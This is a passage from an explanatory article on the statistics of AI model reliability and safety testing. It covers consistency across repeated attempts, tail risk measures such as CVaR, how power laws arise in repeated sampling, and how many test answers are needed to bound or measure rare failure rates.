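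A large gap between pass@k and pass^k is therefore a sign of inconsistency, not of clustering. With two attempts, the gap is exactly 2E[p(1 − p)], twice the part of the variance that comes from random answers to a fixed prompt. A model that always fails on some prompts and always succeeds on the rest has no gap.

A tester can look for clustering by comparing pass^k with the k-th power of pass@1. If the two are close, the model's failure probability is about the same on every task. If pass^k is well above that power and close to pass@1, the failures mostly fall on the same tasks each time. With two attempts, the difference between pass^2 and the square of pass@1 equals Var(p), the part of the variance that comes from differences between tasks.

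### Easy questions, asked again and again

On November 24, 2026, Google DeepMind released a test of whether models can answer easy questions correctly every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 prompts covering 20 basic skills, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variants.

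The top five of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single attempt. They solved every family at least once, but on average they solved only 85.8% of families every time. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 92.4% every time, and the weakest of the 18 solved 18.6%. The weakest model also solved nearly every family at least once, so its low score came mostly from inconsistency.

Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that a model passes a family under the stricter measure, "family pass^4", only if it gives four correct answers to each of four prompts, or 16 in all. Astra answered 97.8% of prompts correctly, so if its errors were spread evenly, it would pass about 70% of families (the 16th power of 97.8%). It passed 92.4%, which suggests that its errors were clustered in fewer families. Because of the measure's name,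 readers might use the fourth power instead, which is 91.5%, and wrongly conclude that the errors were spread almost evenly.

Astra's failures were therefore strongly clustered. With 136 families, its score has a margin of error of roughly 4.5 percentage points, far too small to explain a 22-point difference. The other leading models show the same pattern. If errors had been spread evenly, the top five models would have had family scores of about 52% to 72%, but they actually scored between 80.5% and 92.4%.

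A model that never failed on 92.4% of families and got about 29% of answers wrong in the others would match both of Astra's scores. A model that always failed on a dozen prompts spread over ten families would roughly match them too. The family score doesn't distinguish these two models, because always failing one of a family's four prompts is enough to fail the family. Kelly and colleagues also calculate pass^4 for single prompts, which is better suited to this question.

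Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Errors about a position, direction or path in an image made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects made up 23%. But 58% of the prompts (316 of 544) include an image, so these errors are less concentrated than the 73% suggests. The figures imply that prompts with images failed about twice as often as those without, or somewhat more if some errors on image prompts weren't visual. Longer reasoning helped much less with visual tasks than with text and symbols.

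The exam probably overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also wanted questions on which a failure would look absurd, but people found the questions harder than that suggests. At least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, yet Faisal reports that the raters' average accuracy was 90.8%, below the 96% to 98% of the top models. The raters do not seem to have been asked to answer each question 16 times in a row.

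### How the scores get misread

Astra failed one in thirteen families, and a single wrong answer out of 16 is enough to fail a family. In *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, Rojas (2026) misreports this as even the best model getting one in thirteen easy questions wrong. On a single attempt, Astra got about one answer in 45 wrong.

The headline of Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026) means that none of 18 AI models answered correctly every time. That is a very demanding standard, because each model gave 3,264 answers, six to every prompt. A model that made one random error per 1,000 answers on average would have a 96% chance of making at least one error in the test.

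Rojas quotes the phrase "jagged intelligence" from the announcement by Kaggle, the website that hosts the exam. It refers to models that do very well in one area and fail at something a child could do in another. The gap does not measure this, because a perfectly jagged model, always right on some tasks and always wrong on the rest, would have a gap of zero.

Rojas also warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy could fail most tasks that have many steps. At 97% accuracy, it would fail most tasks of 23 or more steps if every step is a fresh draw from the same mix of questions. This is true whether errors are clustered or random, because each step has the same 3% chance of error. The calculation doesn't work for an agent that repeats one step 23 times. If that step is a weak spot, the agent will fail early, and otherwise it may never fail.

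### Consistency scores for agents

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University measured inconsistency in AI agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each of 165 questions from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They used twelve measures, grouped into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety.

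Their measure of consistent outcomes is the average over tasks of

(2s − 1)²

where s is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs have the same outcome, 0.36 if one run differs and 0.04 if two do. Since (2s − 1)² equals 1 − 4s(1 − s), this is another way to measure the gap between pass@2 and pass^2. Consistent failure counts as much as consistent success, so model B scores 1 on this measure and model A scores 0.96.

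With only five runs, the scores come out slightly too high. A task that an agent completes exactly half the time should score 0, but its expected score is 0.2, because five runs never split evenly.

Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in all the models, and agents that could solve a task often failed on some attempts. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action across runs but in a different order. Most still performed well when the researchers made tools fail at random, but many were sensitive to rewording of the instructions. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on customer service tasks and hardly any on the GAIA benchmark.

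This measure isn't entirely independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures that way. A model with 99% accuracy can't score below 0.96, however random its errors are, while a model with 50% accuracy can score anything from 0 to 1. The within-prompt correlation ρ adjusts for accuracy and separates models A and B completely.

Mistakes in the answer key can also make an agent look consistent, since an agent that does the task correctly will be marked wrong every time. An earlier study had found errors in 24 of the 50 original tasks in the airline part of the customer-service benchmark. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, accuracy rose markedly but consistency didn't reliably improve. They also set the temperature to zero where they could, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use.

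They leave safety out of their overall reliability score and report it separately, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still get a good average.

### Why the average improves slowly

If each attempt at a single task independently succeeds with probability s, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − s)ᵏ, which falls exponentially as k grows. With s at one half, ten attempts all fail about once in 1,000 times. But researchers studying mathematics problems and jailbreaks found that this chance, averaged over many tasks, fell much more slowly. It roughly followed a power law, k⁻ᵇ, in which each doubling of the number of attempts cuts the average by the same fraction.

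Schaeffer and colleagues explain how both can be true. Suppose success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average chance that all k attempts fail is then

∫₀¹ (1 − s)ᵏ ds = 1/(k + 1)

After nine attempts, 10% of tasks are still unsolved, and it takes 99 attempts to reduce this to 1%. If every task had a success probability of one half, seven attempts would bring it below 1%. The unsolved share falls slowly because the easy tasks are solved early. After k attempts, most of the unsolved tasks have a success probability below or not far above 1/k, and these need many more attempts.

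The same argument works for other distributions. Suppose that near zero the density of success probabilities behaves like C sᵇ⁻¹, where C and b are positive constants. When k is large, only tasks with a small s are still unsolved, and for them (1 − s)ᵏ is close to e⁻ᵏˢ. The average chance that every attempt fails is then approximately

∫₀^∞ C sᵇ⁻¹ e⁻ᵏˢ ds = C Γ(b) k⁻ᵇ

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a fixed number for any given b. The even spread is the case where b and C are both 1. A smaller b means that more tasks have success probabilities near zero. If b is one half, it takes four times as many attempts to halve the number of unsolved tasks, instead of twice as many. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, under mild conditions: if the average follows a power law, the density near zero must have this form.

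The tail in this result consists of tasks with a tiny chance of success on each attempt. In jailbreaking, success means that the attack works, so these are the prompts on which the model is safest. A power law in an attack test therefore shows that some prompts need very many attempts before they work, but not whether a few others are especially dangerous.

The data covered 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts. Llama 3 8B was an exception to the power law because attackers succeeded on every harmful prompt within the number of attempts allowed. The model had no group of very resistant prompts to slow the fall in its average failure rate. Model B wouldn't follow a power law either. Its chance of success is exactly zero on 1% of prompts, so its failure rate would stay at 1% however many attempts it had.

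The explanation also gives a better way to predict what more attempts will achieve. The usual method is to measure the average success rate at several values of k and extend the line to larger k. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit a distribution to the success counts of all the tasks. A task with no successes in 100 attempts could have a success probability from zero to about 1%, but the share of such tasks still helps determine the shape of the distribution near zero.

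On artificial data with a known exponent b, this method's relative error was about a tenth of the usual method's. Equivalently, it needed 100 to 10,000 times less computing to reach the same accuracy. On the real data, Schaeffer and colleagues could check only that the two methods roughly agreed when both used all the samples. The methods agreed more closely for mathematics than for jailbreaks.

### Repeated attempts in safety tests

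In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) tests safety by sending a model the same prompt many times, at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8. Engineers similarly expose electronic parts to heat and vibration so that weaknesses show up sooner. The test used about 90 prompts from 18 risk categories. For comparison, Broadwater also ran a conventional test with three answers to each prompt at temperature 0.

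Models with similar scores on the conventional test sometimes had substantially different failure rates under repeated sampling. This is plausible, since three answers at temperature zero are often nearly identical. But the longer test changed the temperature as well as the number of answers, so repetition may not explain all of the difference. Failure was also defined broadly, as any answer that the grader didn't label safe and coherent. That included gibberish, which is likely to be more common at high temperatures.

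Broadwater treats each answer to a given prompt, at a given temperature, as an independent trial with a fixed chance of failure. He calls this a practical approximation and acknowledges that conditions on the provider's servers could make answers fail together, which would make the margins of error too narrow. The assumption is probably close to true for separate answers to one prompt.

Treating answers as independent becomes much less safe when a tester pools answers to different prompts, as GPT-4o's results on GAIA showed. If the within-prompt correlation is one half, 100 answers to each of 90 prompts estimate the error rate about as precisely as one answer to each of 180 prompts.

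Pooling can also distort a forecast of how often a user will see failures. If a customer sends the same prompt 100 times, a pooled failure rate of 1% seems to imply a 63% chance of at least one failure. That is correct for model A, which fails 1% of the time on every prompt. Model B always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest, so the chance of any failure is only 1%, but a customer who has picked one of the failing prompts will get 100 failures.

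## Which statistics describe the worst part of the distribution?

Developers can describe a model's worst cases with several statistics, most of them borrowed from finance and economics. The choice matters, because two statistics can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders. Model A fails 1% of the time on every prompt, while model B always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest:

| Statistic | Model A | Model B |
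|---|---|---|
| 95% quantile of failure probability | 1% | 0% |
| 99.5% quantile of failure probability | 1% | 100% |
| CVaR, worst 5% of prompts | 1% | 20% |
| CVaR, worst 1% of prompts | 1% | 100% |
| Share of failures from the worst 1% of prompts | 1% | 100% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 99% | 0% to 99% |
| Chance of harm above a threshold (example below) | 0.001% | 0% to 0.1% |

A quantile is a level that a chosen share of prompts stay within. The β-quantile of the failure probability p(x) is

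Q(β) = the smallest q for which P(p(x) ≤ q) ≥ β

A quantile suits a guarantee about most prompts, such as that 95% of them will fail no more than once in 100 attempts. Model B easily meets that guarantee, because the quantile doesn't measure how often the other 5% fail.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, averages over everything beyond the cut-off. For the worst fraction t of prompts, it is

CVaRₜ = (1/t) ∫₀ᵗ Q(1 − u) du

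This makes CVaR a better way to compare models when the worst cases matter. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) uses the fact that CVaR is also an upper limit on the error rate of any group that makes up at least a fraction t of the prompts. Model B's error rate therefore can't exceed 20% in any group that makes up 5% or more of the prompts, even one that nobody thought to test. A developer can also start from the highest acceptable error rate and work out how small a group can be before the model might exceed it. If that rate is 10%, model B stays within it for every group that makes up at least 10% of the prompts.

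The share of failures that come from the worst fraction t of prompts is t × CVaRₜ / m, where m is the overall error rate. A high share means that a developer could remove most failures by fixing, blocking or rerouting a few prompts. It doesn't show whether failures are common enough to be worth addressing.

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any of a set of groups chosen in advance:

min over groups g of (1 − E[p(x) | x in g])

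Worst-group accuracy, a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, helps a developer decide whether the model is good enough for every language or type of customer. The score depends on how the prompts are grouped. A model with 99% average accuracy scores 0% if one group consists entirely of prompts it fails on, and 99% if those prompts are spread evenly over the groups. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a study of medical predictions, notes that the best achievable score can differ from group to group, so a low score doesn't always mean the model could be improved.

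The last statistic is P(H > h), the chance that a request causes more harm than a threshold h. Suppose this happens only when the model gets a question about drug doses wrong, and such questions make up 0.1% of requests. The chance is then one in 100,000 for model A. For model B, it is zero if the model answers all dose questions correctly and one in 1,000 if it always fails on them. Multiplying P(H > h) by the number of requests gives the expected number of serious incidents, which a developer can compare with a tolerable number.

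### Why CVaR needs more than one answer per prompt

CVaR adds nothing to the error rate if a tester has only one pass-or-fail answer to each prompt. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, show that it is then simply

CVaRₜ = min(1, m/t)

The proof only requires counting failures. With an error rate of m, n prompts produce mn failures. If m is smaller than t, the worst tn results include all the failures and some successes, so their average is mn/(tn), or m/t. Otherwise, the worst tn results are all failures, and their average is 1. With an error rate of 1%, CVaR for the worst 5% is therefore 20% for both models, which is correct for model B but 20 times too high for model A.

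Collecting several answers to the same question makes CVaR informative because it helps show whether a failure was bad luck. Zhai and colleagues describe five classifiers that are each 90% accurate, with no more than one wrong on any case. If the system picks one of the five at random each time, no case has a failure probability above 20%, so CVaR for the worst 10% is 0.2. A single 90% accurate classifier that always gives the same answers would have a CVaR of 1. Repeated answers also don't help with a language model that always gives the same reply because it runs at temperature zero.

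CVaR can also add information when testers grade how harmful each answer is. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used three language models to judge answers from 11 models to 901 prompts on sensitive social topics. It combined scores for bias, unfairness, unethical content and unreliable information into one harm score between 0 and 1. For ten of the 11 models, the average score on the worst 5% of prompts was between 0.96 and 1, so they were hard to tell apart. A logarithmic scale, −log(1 − score), separated the models more clearly, with values from 1.7 to 8.4.

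Abhishek and colleagues' table only weakly supports their argument that averages hide differences in the worst cases. Ranking the models by CVaR gives the same order as ranking them by average harm, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which have nearly equal averages, change places. On these prompts, a developer who looked only at the average would have made almost the same choice as one who used CVaR.

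### The worst prompts look worse than they are

The main trap with all these statistics is that the worst results in a sample are partly bad luck. Suppose 1,000 prompts all have a failure probability of 1%, and a tester samples ten answers to each. The chance that a given prompt fails at least twice is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.0043

About four prompts will therefore show a failure rate of 20% or more by chance. The ten prompts with the highest observed failure rates will average about 14%, so a tester who took this as the CVaR for the worst 1% would overestimate it by a factor of 14. Those ten prompts will also account for about 14% of the failures instead of 1%. Even with 100 answers per prompt, the observed CVaR would be about 4.4%.

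Groups have the same problem, as in the earlier example of 20 groups with 50 prompts each. If the model's true accuracy is 90% in every group, the lowest observed accuracy will be about 81.5% on average. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found that all the common summaries of differences between groups exaggerate them in this way. For the variance, they give the exact size of the error:

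expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

In the example with 20 groups, the true variance is zero and the sampling variance is 0.1 × 0.9 / 50 = 0.0018. The groups' measured error rates will therefore have a standard deviation of about 4.2 percentage points.

A tester can correct the variance by subtracting an estimate of the sampling variance. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, doesn't solve the problem because resampling adds a second source of noise. Lum and colleagues propose an estimate that subtracts both sources. On a standard income dataset, the differences between groups were statistically significant before the correction but not after it.

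### Measuring again

As with suspected weak spots, the simplest remedy is to retest the worst-looking prompts and count only the new answers. If the tester in the example collects 100 new answers to each of the ten worst prompts, about 1% will fail, which is the true rate. For model B, all of them will fail.

The new measurement is unbiased for the chosen prompts, but those prompts may not be the true worst 1%. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) points out that prompts with the same number of observed failures, even zero, can have different failure probabilities. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has a 60% chance of not failing in ten answers. On average, the original figure is therefore too high for the worst 1% of the tested prompts and the new one is too low, so reporting both is useful.

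Li and colleagues use a similar method when there is only one answer per prompt. They split the data in two and train a program on one half to predict the failure rate from features such as the user's age or the length of the prompt. They use the other half to estimate CVaR and correct for prediction errors. The method can find groups that nobody defined in advance, but only if the chosen features distinguish them.

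### Shrinking noisy rates towards the average

A tester who can't collect more answers can instead move each observed rate towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage. A common approach, the beta-binomial model, assumes that failure probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) uses it for success rates on 57 problems, and chooses a and b to make the results on all the problems as likely as possible. A prompt with u failures in k answers then has an estimated failure probability of

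(a + u) / (a + b + k)

Suppose the average failure rate is 1% and one prompt has failed twice in ten attempts. If the overall results suggest that prompts differ little, with a = 1 and b = 99, its estimated failure rate is 3/110, or 2.7%. If they suggest that nearly all prompts either always fail or never fail, with a = 0.01 and b = 0.99, the estimate is 2.01/11, or 18%.

These estimates are better than the raw rates for individual prompts, but they vary less than the true probabilities do, so a CVaR calculated from them would be too low. Calculating CVaR from the fitted curve is better. With a = 1 and b = 99, the curve gives an average failure probability of 5.5% for the worst 1% of prompts.

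That figure depends on the assumed shape of the curve, which can be badly wrong for the very worst prompts. For example, the two earlier hypothetical models with a within-prompt correlation of about 0.10 also share an error rate of 1%, so they would have the same matching beta curve. But on the worst 0.1% of prompts, one fails every time and the other fails about 11% of the time.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested the beta curve on real data from 16 models, which each attempted 99 programming problems five times. On average, a model succeeded either every time or never on about 80% of the problems. The fitted values of a and b were all below 1, which gives a U-shaped curve. Small errors in the estimated variance can change such a fit considerably. The researchers also fitted the curve to half of the problems and used it to predict what share of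 the other half a model would solve all five times. The average error was 7.9 percentage points, slightly worse than the 7.7 points from assuming that both halves had the same share.

### Bounding the risk with stated confidence

A developer may need more than a best estimate before a release. Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Risk Control*, developed a method for choosing the standing instructions that a chatbot receives along with each user's question. The developer picks a risk measure R, a limit α and an acceptable chance of error δ. The method then returns a set of instructions, possibly empty, for which

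P(R ≤ α for every instruction in the set) ≥ 1 − δ

The method scores the answers on a sample of questions and calculates a curve that probably lies above every quantile of the true distribution of scores. Averaging this curve over the worst fraction of answers gives an upper bound on CVaR. A similar method bounds the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality. The coefficient for failures per prompt would be 0 for model A and 0.99 for model B.

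In one experiment, Zollo and colleagues tested 20 candidate instructions on 3,500 questions and automatically scored each answer's toxicity from 0 to 1. They wanted to be 95% confident that at least 92.5% of answers would score 0.05 or lower. On new questions, the instructions that produced the most helpful answers overall missed this target, but the most helpful ones that the method accepted met it.

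A binomial calculation shows roughly what such a guarantee requires. If 7.5% of all answers were over the toxicity limit, a sample of 3,500 would contain about 262 such answers on average, and 236 or fewer only about 5% of the time. A developer who finds 236 or fewer (6.7% of the sample) can therefore be 95% confident that the true share is below 7.5%. With 20 candidates, the developer can divide the 5% chance of error equally among them, which lowers the maximum to about 220, or 6.3%. The method in the experiment needs a slightly larger margin because its curve must hold at every quantile at once.

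This guarantee doesn't limit how toxic the other 7.5% of answers can be, so a developer who worries about them should bound CVaR instead. The guarantee also holds only if the sample comes from the same prompt distribution as real use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) makes this dependence explicit by defining a tail in terms of the model, the measure and the prompt distribution.

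Zollo and colleagues show that a bound can fail when the distribution changes. They used ordinary conversations to calculate an upper bound of 0.00078 on the median toxicity. On a set of deliberately harmful requests, the actual median was 0.00083, slightly above the bound. When they adjusted the calculation to make the ordinary conversations resemble the harmful requests, the bound rose to 0.0154. The adjusted bound held, but it was about 19 times the actual median.

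### Do models with equal error rates make equally bad errors?

Some models probably make worse errors than others with the same error rate, but the best-known example, Jason Wang's *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), is weak. Wang asked 21 open-weight models 10,000 factual questions and had other language models grade the severity of each error from 0 to 4, in half-point steps. A wrong middle name scores 1, the wrong year for a major event scores 2, and an invented court case scores 4.

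Wang summarises each model with a formula from the study of earthquakes:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − bm

where N(m) is the number of errors with a severity of at least m. If the slope b is 1, errors become ten times rarer with each extra point of severity. A smaller b means that severe errors are relatively more common. The main example compares DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, which both have an error rate of about 59% but slopes of 0.655 and 1.122. By this measure, DeepSeek's errors have the much heavier tail.

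The actual counts don't support that conclusion. This table from the paper's appendix gives the number of errors per million questions, based on an earlier set of about 4,000:

| Severity at least | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 150,125 | 208,218 |
| 2.0 | 69,424 | 99,975 |
| 2.5 | 11,028 | 18,291 |
| 3.0 | 4,261 | 4,260 |
| 3.5 | 501 | 752 |

DeepSeek has fewer errors than Ministral at every level except 3.0, where each model made about 17. The slopes are misleading because the method picks a different starting point for each model. In the full results, it fits DeepSeek's slope to all errors from 0.5 upwards but Ministral's only to those from 2.5. When Wang used the smaller set of questions and started from 0.5 for Ministral too, Ministral's slope was 0.534, lower than DeepSeek's.

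Other pairs in the same table are more convincing. Qwen3-Next-80B and Mistral-Medium-3 both have error rates of about 59%, but 5.6% of Qwen's answers contain an error of severity 2 or more, compared with 16.1% of Mistral's. Some of this difference may come from the graders. A person checked 340 answers that the graders had scored exactly 2 and found that about a third deserved 0 or 0.5, with the proportion ranging from 15% to 55% across models. If the graders were that much harsher on Mistral than on Qwen, Mistral's true rate of these errors would be about 1.7 times Qwen's instead of 2.9 times.

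The grades are even less reliable for the most severe errors. In a pilot study of 100 answers, a human expert agreed with only 18% of the grades of 2.5 or higher. In a larger study, three people graded 519 answers from 15 models, and the models' slopes ranked similarly under human and automated grading. But about 35 answers per model is too few to measure the rate of rare, severe errors.

The paper's title calls these distributions "heavy-tailed", which can't be strictly true because no error can score above 4. Wang acknowledges this and uses the term for distributions that fall more slowly than an exponential curve within the scale. The ranking of models by slope changed almost completely when the scale had five levels instead of nine. For a decision about deployment, the share of answers above a given severity is easier to interpret than the slope and doesn't depend on a fitted curve.

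### Severity in air traffic control

*Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) weights errors by their consequences in a single job. It tests whether models can extract the details of 500 air traffic control instructions to pilots. Ratings from 40 controllers in three countries determine the weight of each detail. An aircraft's callsign, runway or altitude has a weight of 1, a condition such as "after passing RIVER" has 0.5, and a radio frequency has 0.4.

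An ordinary weighted average would let a model make up for a wrong altitude by getting several minor details right. Chang and colleagues therefore use a weighted geometric mean:

score = exp(Σ wᵢ log(0.00001 + mᵢ) / Σ wᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight of a detail and mᵢ is 1 if the model got it right and 0 if not. Suppose an instruction contains a callsign, an altitude and a condition. A model that misses only the condition gets 0.8 by the weighted average but 0.1 by the geometric mean. If it misses only the altitude, the scores are 0.6 and 0.01.

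GPT-5.4 scored 0.737 on a standard accuracy measure and 0.541 on the new score, a geometric mean. A geometric mean is never higher than an ordinary average with the same weights, so the drop alone doesn't prove that the standard measure overstates safety. Better evidence is that when the controllers rated how acceptable 200 of the models' outputs were, their ratings correlated more strongly with the new score (0.68) than with the weighted average (0.59) or the standard measure (0.44). The new score also reverses some model rankings. GPT-5.1 beats DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the standard measure, 0.720 to 0.667, but loses on the new one, 0.451 to 0.487.

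In a second test, models judged how dangerous a pilot's mistakes were in repeating back an instruction. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-Plus had almost the same score for extracting details, but GPT-4o-mini underestimated the danger in 45.9% of cases and Qwen-Plus in 4.9%. Since 30% of the cases contained no mistake, GPT-4o-mini underrated about 66% of the actual mistakes and Qwen-Plus about 7%. Chang and colleagues chose equal numbers of ten types of case, so these figures don't predict how often the models would underestimate the danger with real pilots.

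A model can also avoid underestimating danger by exaggerating it. Without extra training or examples, Llama-3.1-8B underestimated the danger in 3.1% of cases, the lowest rate of the six models tested that way, but it judged the level of danger correctly in only 24.4%.

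## How many tests does a rare failure need?

To support a claim that a model fails less than once in 1,000 answers, a tester needs about 3,000 independent answers with no failures. To support a claim of less than once in a million, the tester needs about three million. Both figures assume a perfect grader and a correct answer key, and even a few mistakes in either can outnumber the failures the tester is looking for.

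If the true error rate is m, the chance that n independent answers are all clean is (1 − m)ⁿ. The tester finds the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. At any higher rate, a result with no failures would be even less likely, so the tester can rule those rates out with 95% confidence. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

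Kaur applies the rule to eight widely used safety tests. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, the result supports an upper limit of 0.57% on its failure rate. The largest of the eight tests has 2,100 questions, which lowers the limit to 0.14%, so none of them can support a claim of "below 0.1%". Angell and colleagues used 313 requests from StrongREJECT. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 times has a 73% chance of giving none if it answers each of those requests once.

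The rarer a failure is, the less a clean test result should reassure a tester. Suppose a tester thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. After 520 answers without a failure, the probability that the rate is 1% falls to about 7%. If the two equally likely rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the probability of the higher rate only to 44%.

Good models can easily fail this kind of test. A model with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, has only a 22% chance of giving 3,000 answers without a failure. A larger test can support the same limit while allowing some failures, with about 4,700 answers if one fails or 6,300 if two do. The developer has to choose the size in advance, because anyone who keeps rerunning a test will eventually get a clean run. If the true rate is 0.1%, 14 runs of 3,000 answers give about an even chance of at least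 one clean run.

### Measuring the rate itself

Measuring a failure rate takes far more answers than putting a limit on it. If the answers are independent, the standard error of a rate m measured on n answers is √(m(1 − m)/n), so a standard error of a tenth of the rate requires about 100/m answers. Kim and colleagues calculate that a rate of one in 100,000 would require ten million answers. About 100 of those would be failures, and measuring any other rare failure this precisely would also take about 100 failures.

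| Error rate | Clean answers needed to support "below this rate" | Answers needed for a standard error of a tenth of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 99,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 100 million |

At one cent per answer, ten million answers cost $100,000. For an agent that spends $5 on each task, they cost $50 million.

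Comparing two models also takes many prompts. Kaur estimates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 23%.

The usual margin of error, 1.96 standard errors either side of the result, doesn't work when there are few failures. If a test finds none, the formula gives a margin of zero, which implies certainty that the model never fails. With one failure in 1,000 answers, it gives a range from −0.1% to 0.3%, while an exact binomial calculation gives 0.003% to 0.56%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, advise against the usual method for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, but when failures are rare, even thousands of questions may be too few for it to work.

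### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced these limits long before language models. In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued that nobody could measure the reliability of life-critical software by testing it. Aircraft designers wanted flight-control software to fail no more than about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340 years on 1,000 computers.

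Butler and Finelli also considered getting round the problem by having several teams write the same program separately and the aircraft follow the majority. If the versions fail independently, an engineer can calculate the tiny chance that most of them fail together. But confirming that they fail independently at such low rates would take just as much testing. The same objection applies when a developer calculates that if a model fails once in 1,000 times and a safety filter misses one failure in 1,000, only one answer in a million will be an undetected failure. The filter may miss the failures that the model is most likely to produce.

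In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked how many miles of driving it would take to show that self-driving cars were safe. Accidents on American roads killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher, a company would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars driving day and night about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before they went on sale.

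Language models are easier to test than cars, since a developer can run thousands of copies at once and a failure in a well-isolated test hurts nobody. But a developer can also easily collect many answers that contain much less information than their number suggests.

### Why related prompts count for less

Ten answers to one prompt tell a tester less about the average than one answer to each of ten prompts. If each score has variance V and any two answers to the same prompt have correlation ρ, the average of k answers has variance V(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k, instead of V/k. A test with n answers in total is therefore worth

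n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent answers, a number known as the effective sample size. With 100 prompts, ten answers to each and a correlation of one half, 1,000 answers are worth about 180. Even unlimited answers to those 100 prompts would be worth only 200.

Prompts that resemble each other give less information than the same number of independent prompts. If the 520 prompts of a safety test came from templates with 25 versions each, and scores within a template had a correlation of only 0.1, they would give about as much information as 153 independent prompts. Kaur points out that an attacker who sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one test rather than 100.

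Clustering also weakens the zero-failure bound. If all 1,000 answers to the 100 prompts are clean, treating them as independent gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate. Counting only the prompts gives 3%, which holds however strong the correlation is. If failure probabilities follow a beta distribution with a correlation of one half, the limit is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the effective sample size gives 1.6%, but Kaur warns against this shortcut because the effective sample size describes the variance of an average and isn't a number of trials. Kaur recommends reporting the exact limit for the actual count, which is too optimistic on its own, alongside one that allows for the correlation.

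A published result can be ambiguous when it's unclear what was counted. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 harmful prompts, and the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of the prompts. The share of prompts with a bad answer was 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. The share of answers that were bad could have been anywhere from 0.24%, if each of the four prompts had one bad answer, to 1.2%, if all five were bad.

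### Standard errors for grouped questions

Many tests contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage of text. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences that estimates the effect of these groups directly from the scores:

SE² (clustered) = SE² (ordinary) + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions from the same group, and s̄ is the overall average. The sum covers every such pair, in both orders. Two failures in one group make the sum larger, while a failure and a success make it smaller. If scores within groups are unrelated, the extra term is close to zero.

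On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error for Anthropic's models was 3.05 times the ordinary one. That loses as much precision as discarding about 89% of the questions. The ratio was 1.88 on a mathematics test that asks the same questions in several languages, and only 1.10 on another reading test. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that does these calculations.

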